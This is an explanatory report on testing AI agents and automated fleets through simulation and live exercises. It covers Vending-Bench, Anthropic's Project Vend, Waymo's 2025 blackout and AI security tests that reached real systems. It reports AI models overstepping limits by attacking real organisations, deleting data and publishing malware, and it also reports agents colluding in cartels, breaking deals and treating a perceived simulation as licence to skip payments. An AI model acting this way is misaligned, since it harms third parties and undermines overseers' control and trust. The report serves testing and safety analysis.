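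WW has since become a routine tool for testing software. Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, describe a "Test Universe" of more than 80,000 test users that interact on WW every day. Meta's employees can take over a test user and try out new features in a network that contains no real users. More than 21,000 employees had done so by August 2023.

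The same researchers measured whether automated tests find more crashes when the test accounts have a simulated history. They tested ten versions of each of five apps, using both new accounts and accounts that had already built up friends, posts and messages in WW. The tests found 260 crashes with the new accounts and 560 with the others, an increase of 115%. Most of the increase came from Facebook's Android app. In the other four apps combined, the number of crashes rose from 140 to 174, or 24%.

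Empty accounts were still useful because they reached some screens that fuller accounts missed, such as those for new users. A bank that fills its replica with typical customers should likewise include some who have just opened accounts.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench test uses a much smaller simulation, in which an AI agent runs a vending machine with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. The individual tasks are easy, and *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) examines whether a model can keep doing them sensibly for months.

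The agent orders goods by email from simulated versions of real wholesalers. GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about each firm from the web. The goods arrive a few simulated days later. A second agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash.

No customer ever speaks to the agent. Once a day, the simulation calculates how much of each product people buy, roughly as follows:

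sales = usual sales × effect of price × effects of the day, month, weather and product range + random variation

GPT-4o sets the usual sales, a reference price and how strongly buyers react to a different price. As an example with invented figures, suppose a machine usually sells ten cans a day at $2 and each 1% price increase cuts sales by 1.5%. Raising the price to $2.50 would cut sales by 37.5%, to 6.25 cans a day before the other effects. Sales can't exceed the stock in the machine.

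A run lasts 2,000 messages, or until the agent has been unable to pay the fee for ten days in a row. It typically takes 5 to 10 hours and uses about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold goods. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, more than four times its starting money. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and finished with $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

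In Sonnet's shortest run, a small error escalated over about 18 simulated days. The model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so there was nothing to put in the machine. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent increasingly desperate emails and announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee was still being charged, it tried to contact the FBI.

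Other models failed more quietly. OpenAI's o3-mini spent long periods waiting for the next day without ordering or restocking. The agents could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history and had to keep notes of anything older. Yet failures did not tend to begin when the history reached that limit, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them.

### A real shop in an office

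Anthropic and Andon Labs then let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

Parts of this shop were simulated too. Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose emails never reached a real supplier. The staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

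According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods. After one of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and the agent sold many of them for less than it had paid. It offered staff 25% off, although almost all its customers were staff. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also turned down an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online.

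For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave the agent better tools and put another agent above it as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting them, but doubts that the chief executive helped. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled.

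The shop remained easy to trick. Both agents were ready to agree on a future price for onions until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Anthropic also lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

Andon Labs had similar experiences in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

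In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It opened a shop in San Francisco in April (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*), and it also runs a café in Stockholm. In a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, said that vending machines had become too easy for the models. The new businesses are still hard for them, and the café lost about 6,000 in a few months under Google's Gemini (he did not give the currency). Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

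GPT seemed to do better, but Petersson did not consider this a fair test because the café no longer had the publicity and unusual demand of its opening weeks. In November, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The San Francisco shop, which Claude runs, was also losing money.

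### What the simulation had left out

Andon Labs later released a second version of the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could make about $63,000 in the year. *AutoVend* (2026), by other researchers, examines the cost of physical work by having an agent manage 20 machines and pay for every visit to restock one. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple set of rules for managing stock.

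| | First Vending-Bench | Real machines and shops | Later simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining and jokes | None from customers, whom an equation replaced | Daily attempts to get discounts or mislead the agent | Refund demands, and rival agents that make deals |
| Deception | Not part of the design | False votes and made-up claims | Suppliers that try to exploit the agent |
| Staff who intervene | None | Staff checked emails, gave advice and reversed decisions | Apparently none |
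| Physical delivery | Goods arrived in days and software stocked the machine | People restocked for a fee and were sometimes slow to respond | Late and failed deliveries, and paid visits in AutoVend |
| Errors that grow over weeks | Present from the start | Abandoned discounts came back, and agents forgot their own rules | Runs of a full year |

Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that its experience with real machines inspired the "real-world messiness" in the second version, but does not link each addition to a particular incident. The refund demands may well have come from real incidents. The dishonest suppliers are very unlikely to have come from the first month of Project Vend, because Andon Labs was the supplier then.

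The first simulation's biggest omission was realistic customers. It represented them with an equation, so nobody asked for discounts, and an agent that chose reasonable prices and kept the machine full would make money. In the office, the same agent would also have had to refuse dozens of these requests. Real customers also lied in ways that a programmer would be unlikely to invent. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* recounts that, during a vote an agent had organised, one customer claimed to be voting on behalf of 164,000 Apple employees. Using a language model to play the customers would help, though simulated customers tend to be politer and more cooperative than real ones.

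From the beginning, the simulation was right about errors that build up over weeks. In August 2026, the agent running the San Francisco shop decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written a policy on lateness and then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Forgotten orders had been a typical failure in Vending-Bench a year and a half earlier.

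The simulation also gave fair warning of how an agent may react when help does not come. The simulated agent that tried to call the FBI had gone wrong after waiting for stock that had not arrived. In one real deployment, the agent acting as chief executive went wrong in much the same way when customers were asking for refunds and Andon Labs' staff, who handled refunds by hand, did not respond for a while. It filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created a stream of pointless tasks. This was in effect an unplanned failure exercise, with the human staff as the service that stopped responding.

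Staff also limited the damage in the real shops. One agent sold $50 credits for $1 each, and a customer bought a thousand of them, a loss of $49,000 on paper. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. In San Francisco, people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). A simulation without supervisors shows how far the agent would go alone, which may be further than alert staff would let it. The live result includes the staff's help, so a manager who looks only at the final loss could underestimate the agent's mistakes. The bank should therefore record every intervention in a live exercise, and run its simulation both with and without invited staff who can overrule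 the assistant.

These are not controlled comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money in the simulation and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money in the office, but they were different models with different tools, and the office customers were unusually keen to cause trouble. The second phase of Project Vend changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and Anthropic noticed that employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Some of the improvement may have come from this change in the customers' behavior. Anthropic could have learned more by running the shop's model in the simulation with the same tools and instructions, then comparing the two month by month.

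### Running the same collapse many times

Anthropic never found out why its AI shopkeeper claimed, on 1 April 2025, that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The company had only one shop and could not rerun that day. Petersson calls this the "N equals one problem", meaning that a single incident shows that something can happen but not how often.

A simulation can solve this if its owner pays for enough runs. Five runs are too few, because if one of them collapses, the true collapse rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (a 95% confidence interval). With 100 collapses in 500 runs, the interval is about 16.5% to 23.5%. Doing the same with real shops would take 500 of them, while 500 simulated runs at 25 million tokens each would use 12.5 billion tokens and cost $25,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per million.

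Running a simulation more times does not show behaviour that the simulation leaves out. If simulated customers cannot ask for a discount, the agent will give nothing away to them in 500 runs or in 50,000. The extra runs make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, and the added precision may reassure a manager.

This limit applies mainly to the world around the agent, because the agent itself can still surprise its testers. Vending-Bench led to emails to the FBI, though nobody designed it to. In a later version where several agents compete, they formed price cartels and lied to suppliers without being told to. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements while winning one such contest with a record profit of $11,182. A bank can reasonably use a simulation to look for unexpected behaviour in its assistant,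 but it should not expect to discover unexpected behaviour in its customers that way.

An agent may also recognise the simulation, as with OpenAI's replays. A slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), the organiser of the conference where Petersson spoke, shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

### Bringing live experience back into the simulation

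Defenders of simulation can reply that its gaps can be closed over time. Each surprise in the real shop gives the builders something to add to the simulation, and they did make additions in Vending-Bench 2. After a few years, the simulation might contain most of what customers commonly do, and builders could test every new model on all of it before the model serves anyone. This is a strong argument for running a simulation alongside a small live service.

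Andon Labs can also use live experience more directly, by copying a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continuing the copy as a simulation. Petersson demonstrated this with a copy of the San Francisco shop made just before he went on stage. He asked the copied agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real shop.

The company used the method to study an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. To measure how often models would play the song, it gave several of them the same request 25 times each, using a copy of the station. Grok 4.3 played it in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. But a model that would play the song 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of not playing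 it in any of 25 trials.

The bank could do the same with its next real incident. It could save the assistant's state from when the model company's service slowed down, then replay the next hour hundreds of times with different backup models or instructions. This would work best for decisions made soon after the copy begins. Petersson says the agent cannot recognise the simulation in the first few turns, but everything after that is invented again, including the customers. A six-week exercise would soon contain little from the real business except its history.

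Live records also have gaps. When Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the café's opening hours, it analysed the sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had never been a sale outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. A bank that builds its simulated customers from a year of normal service risks the same mistake. If no reply took an hour that year, its records contain no customers who waited that long.

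People also change their behaviour in response to the fixes. At Anthropic, employees who could no longer get easy discounts turned to onion contracts and disputed elections. Fraudsters would presumably adapt faster than office workers playing a game, because they have more to gain. If builders update a simulation only after each incident, it will reproduce past incidents but may miss new ones.

The bank can find out how much this matters by testing the simulation as a forecast, as OpenAI did with its replays. Each quarter, it would compare the problems the simulation predicted with those that occurred in live service, including any the simulation missed. If the simulation still misses whole types of behaviour after several rounds of updates, the bank has good reason to keep part of its exercises live.

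## Waymo's robotaxis in the 2025 San Francisco blackout

A simulated vending business has only one or a few AI agents, so it cannot show what happens when hundreds of agents need human help at once. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, faced this problem in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of the city and traffic lights went dark across it. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights, and most of the time they did. But so many cars stopped to wait for advice from remote staff that they added to the gridlock, and some blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

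### What happened on 20 December

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If its software's confidence is too low, the car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm whether it is safe to cross, and stays where it is until the answer arrives. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

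In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their normal level and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

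Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and, under the regulator's definition, needed outside help. That is about two stops per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing in March, described these stops as more than 1,500 cars. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

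In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, but that figure doesn't reflect how long each stop lasted. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes that Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic. In the remaining cases, about 64, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars, but the city has records of first responders moving at least four.

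*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that a fire crew needed. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because city staff prioritized emergency work over filing reports.

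Waymo's explanation that a surge in requests overloaded its staff cannot account for every obstruction. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation found a Waymo car in their path at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. The city also received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new bookings, but Waymo still had hundreds of cars to clear from jammed streets.

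Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

### A thousand cautious cars and fifty staff

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 50 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request. Each car repeatedly drives, sends a request, waits for someone to be free and gets an answer.

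cycle = driving time + waiting time + answering time

requests answered per minute = number of cars ÷ cycle

On a normal day, a car drives for 30 minutes between requests. If no car has to wait, each one makes a request every 31 minutes, and the staff answer 1,000 ÷ 31 ≈ 32 requests a minute. About 32 of the 50 staff are busy at any time, so a car rarely waits.

In a blackout, each car drives for only 10 minutes between requests. If no car had to wait, the cycle would take 11 minutes and the fleet would send 91 requests a minute, but 50 people can answer only 50. The cycle therefore lengthens to 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 minutes. Each car spends 10 of those minutes driving, nine waiting and one getting its answer, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

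| Situation | Requests answered per minute | Wait for a free person | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 32 | Almost none | 32 |
| Small outage that affects 100 cars | 38 | Almost none | 38 |
| Blackout that affects all 1,000 | 50 | 9 minutes | 500 |
| The same blackout, with two minutes per answer | 25 | 28 minutes | 750 |

A test of one car would find nothing wrong, because somebody is always free to answer its requests. If the simulator answers immediately, the car pauses at a dark junction and drives on. If the tester adds a realistic one-minute delay, the car still moves for 10 minutes in every 11, and most people would accept that much waiting for the sake of caution.

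Studying the staff on ordinary days would be just as misleading. If the cars send requests independently, all 50 people will be busy at once only about 0.2% of the time, so the company would seem to have staff to spare. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because the same dark traffic lights cause many cars to send them at once.

The jam also builds quickly. Ten minutes after the cars start sending requests at the higher rate, about 280 cars are waiting, and after half an hour about 430 are. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after its surge began. If a manager in this example took that long to act, the queue of cars on the streets would already be close to its full size.

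This overload happens without the automatic retries that kept the overloaded service in the Netflix comparison from recovering. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue stops growing at 450 cars and would clear in about 18 minutes if the lights came back on. Recovery is harder on real streets, because a stationary car blocks others. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Smith also suggests that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make the delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

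Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the United States, according to KQED. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 20 in the example. The comparison is rough, because the 70 may include people who were off duty, and SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet. A bank whose AI assistant passes uncertain questions to its call centre has the same weakness. Each handover may be sensible, but a single change that makes the assistant treat every overdraft question as uncertain will send thousands of customers to the same few people.

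### Recorded and reactive road users

A driving simulator also has to simulate the other road users. It can replay a recording, in which case other cars and pedestrians move exactly as they did originally, whatever the tested car does. Or it can model their reactions, so that the car behind brakes when the tested car stops. nuPlan, a widely used simulator, offers both options. Its reactive cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed with a standard formula.

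*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test with recorded road users. The driving software receives camera images and other data from one real moment and commits itself to a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the car along that path among the recorded traffic and calculates a score, in which each part runs from 0 to 1:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × safe gap + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

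A car that waits at a dark signal gets full marks on every measure except progress and scores about 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58, while a car that drives into someone scores 0. This ranking is reasonable, but the test ends after four seconds, so a car that would have waited five seconds gets the same score as one that would have waited forty minutes.

Recordings also contain few emergencies. In NAVSIM's original data, a program that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. After the researchers removed the easy scenes and some faulty ones, the program scored 22% and the humans 95%. A developer can find difficult junctions by filtering recordings like this, but can't find a blackout that nobody recorded.

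Results with recorded traffic can still be informative. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, which sends cars along 220 short routes among simulated road users that react. For the eight driving systems with scores on both, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, though with so few systems the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. An older measure, the distance between the software's path and a human driver's, had a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

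Within the NAVSIM score, progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive results, but collision avoidance had only 0.45. The lower correlation does not show that collisions are unimportant, because all eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% for avoiding them, which left little difference between the systems.

SafeDrive's results are especially relevant to Waymo. It had the best collision score on NAVSIM and came third overall with 91.6, but it fell to fifth on Bench2Drive, where other road users react, with 66.8. SparseDriveV2 scored almost the same on NAVSIM, 92.0, but reached 89.2 on Bench2Drive. Repeated runs of one system vary by about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to SafeDrive's caution, which keeps it from entering gaps in traffic and can leave it stuck. They also mention penalties for slow driving,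 although they say the version of Bench2Drive used in this comparison scores speed separately. Small delays can also add up, since a slightly slow car may miss a green light and then wait through the whole red phase.

Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo's researchers, who found that within one family of models, errors on recorded data predicted failures in reactive simulation fairly consistently. Waymo therefore has some reason to trust recordings when it compares versions of its own software. But Bench2Drive, like NAVSIM, tests one car at a time, so its reactive traffic would show drivers queuing behind a hesitant Waymo car but not 450 other Waymo cars waiting for the same staff.

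### What Waymo had prepared and what it changed

Waymo had prepared for power cuts to some extent. According to its blog post, it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. By December 2025, it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. It has a team of incident managers on duty at all hours, and one of its directors told the city's hearing that the company analyses demand for remote help in detail and can increase the supply.

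Neither the blog post nor the filing mentions a simulation or drill of a city-wide outage. Waymo may have rehearsed one without publishing it, or rehearsed something smaller and found that all went well. In the example, an outage that affects 100 of the 1,000 cars raises the load from 32 requests a minute to 38, which the staff barely notice. At about 300 cars, all 50 staff are busy, and the queue grows with every additional car. A company could therefore get through a dozen small outages without learning how close it was to the limit.

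There had been warnings before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency centre was active, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the Waymo hotline. They got no effective help until the mayor sent a text message. In late 2024, according to Smith, a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning and emergency plans for automated transport. He and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for plans that account for remote assistants becoming overwhelmed.

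Waymo's main changes since the blackout deal with the queue. An internal alert now warns managers when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In the example, if this let the cars drive for 19 minutes between requests instead of 10, the same 50 people could just keep up. Otherwise, the company would need 91. Waymo also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added. SFCTA reports more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

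These changes may work well in the next blackout but not help in other emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped in either case.

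### Who asked for exercises

San Francisco asked for exercises that cover large outages. In February 2026, the city's transportation agency, writing also for the police, fire and emergency departments, urged the state regulator to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans and test them with public agencies. It wanted tabletop exercises and, where an agency requested them, exercises on the road. The requirements would increase with fleet size. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for it to address in that proceeding.

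The state does not seem to have adopted the idea. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers matters such as permits, airports and exemptions from existing rules, but not emergency exercises. The proceeding remains open. In July, Mayor Daniel Lurie, who has little power to set such standards himself, had asked the state for new ones, including proof that companies can handle large-scale incidents. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, as quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026).

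New rules from California's other regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles, require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). When local officials close off an area electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A company could easily meet both targets on an ordinary day, but an exercise could test whether it would still meet them with half its fleet waiting for help.

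In October 2026, the city also barred robotaxis from a large area around its Fleet Week events for the first time, citing the lessons of 4 July (KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*). This works for scheduled events, but not for unpredictable ones such as a substation fire.

### What a digital twin would have to include

Even a digital twin that was unrealistic in most respects could have shown the queue. The calculation with 1,000 cars ignores the streets, the weather and everything the cameras record, but it still produces a queue because it includes the whole fleet and a limited number of staff.

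Waymo could build much of the twin from its own records, which should show where its cars were, when each sent a request, how long the answer took and who was on duty. Data from smaller outages and the December blackout would show how often cars send requests at dark junctions. Waymo could then simulate a power cut at rush hour, or one with twice as many cars. The twin should also include the mobile network, because hiring more staff doesn't help a car that cannot reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular service too.

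It is harder to model how long staff take to answer, because records from normal days may not apply. A crowded junction with no lights takes longer to judge than an ordinary query, and if each answer takes two minutes, the wait in the example rises from nine minutes to 28. Hurried staff might also approve an unsafe crossing, much as doctors accepted wrong AI advice. Waymo could measure response times and wrong approvals in a drill by sending its staff several hundred recorded requests in an hour, including some where the right answer is to wait. No real car would act on the replies.

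The phone line needs a similar test. Call records can show how many people to expect, but a dispatcher who gets no answer calls again, asks a colleague to try or contacts the mayor. Twenty city employees could call the hotline at the same moment, without warning, and time how long they wait for an answer. They would need to keep another line free for real emergencies.

An exercise can use the city's records to set the workload for police and fire crews. On the day of the blackout, emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department received 58% more. The records are much less useful for predicting how a crew will deal with a stopped car. Firefighters may try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally take control and move the car themselves. Finding out how long this takes and whether it works requires a drill with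 real crews and cars on a closed street. A software model would probably assume that the manual controls work, but the mayor's letter cited reports that they had not worked as designed on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

Waymo's managers belong in the drill too, because the length of the jam depended partly on when they suspended the service. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they did not cancel trips immediately because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, and the power company's estimates of when electricity would return proved too optimistic. A tabletop exercise could give them the same estimates and a growing queue, and record when they decide to suspend the service.

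Neither Waymo nor the city can build the whole twin alone, since Waymo has the fleet's records and the city has its dispatchers' and crews' records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the totals three weeks later. The city could compare them with the number of stops a twin predicts, but it would still need to know where each real stop occurred and how long it lasted.

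## Test environments that were connected to real systems

The drill suggested for Waymo's remote staff is harmless only if their answers never reach a real car. Every substitute for a live exercise needs a similar barrier between the test and real systems. The earlier comparison of a live exercise with a staging replica left out the risk that this barrier fails, because it gave the replica no chance of doing harm. Often the barrier is a single setting. In June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max mistakenly sent part of its mailing list a test message with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". The company apologised, and the mistake did no real damage.

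An AI agent that reaches real systems through a similar mistake can do much more harm than a stray email, because it decides for itself what to do next. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models acted against real organisations during security tests.

### Four security tests with an open connection

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems so that it knows what safeguards they need before release. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside testing company, Irregular, built the environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding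 between the two companies, machines in the environment did have access, and neither company knew.

The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and in one scenario the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the real company for its target in four runs, and in the worst one it downloaded users' data and deleted records. The other three incidents each occurred in a single run. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's system and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

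In three of the incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had failed to solve the exercise or lost its target. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and it tried seven more times.

Failure exercises deliberately put agents in the same position. If the bank disables the tool that freezes cards, its assistant cannot freeze a card by the normal route, and a capable agent may look for another. That would be a useful discovery in a sealed copy, but if the copy has a forgotten connection to the real card system, the assistant might freeze or unfreeze a real customer's card.

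### How late the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its own review only after this disclosure, on 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. The first two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

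That review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for outside investigators, and in them found the fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training and from many tests unrelated to security. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

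Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after a test had finished. This was unlikely to catch the incidents, because only six of the 141,006 runs in the July figures belonged to the first three. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of those six. Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm would have had plenty of time to reach somebody while the model was still working.

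Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Sibenco reports that Meta's incident and a second OpenAI incident arose in Irregular's environment, as Anthropic's did. A bank that hires a testing company should therefore do its own check of the barrier, since the company may have made the same mistake for several clients.

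Testers can also leave a connection open deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access in a security test to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also acted against real people and organisations in the institute's tests.

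### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). It thought the models had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the simulation, because it had told them they had no internet access and realistic details are normal in security exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also noted that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Anthropic's had not needed one.

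By September, Anthropic no longer thought this explanation was enough. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic now concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could do harm.

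Fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results of the original model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% in its reasoning as signs of the real internet. This gap does not prove bias, because the fresh copies did not have the original instructions, and a person whose employer has promised that an exercise is sealed will also take a realistic detail as a sign of a well-made simulation.

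The researchers learned more by editing the records of runs at a chosen point, changing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue from there many times.

| Change to the record | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the system was real | Mythos 5 | It said the system might be real in 88% of cases instead of about 11%, but acted outside the test about as often as before |
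| A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Mythos 5 | It always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated alternative |
| A record showing that the target was an established business | Opus 4.7 | It still acted against the target in about two-thirds of cases |
| A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | It acted against the target in 23% of cases instead of 69%, and mostly only read data |
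| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | Opus 4.7 | It always stayed away |

The first result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted only because it thought nothing was real, evidence to the contrary should have made it more cautious. Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part.

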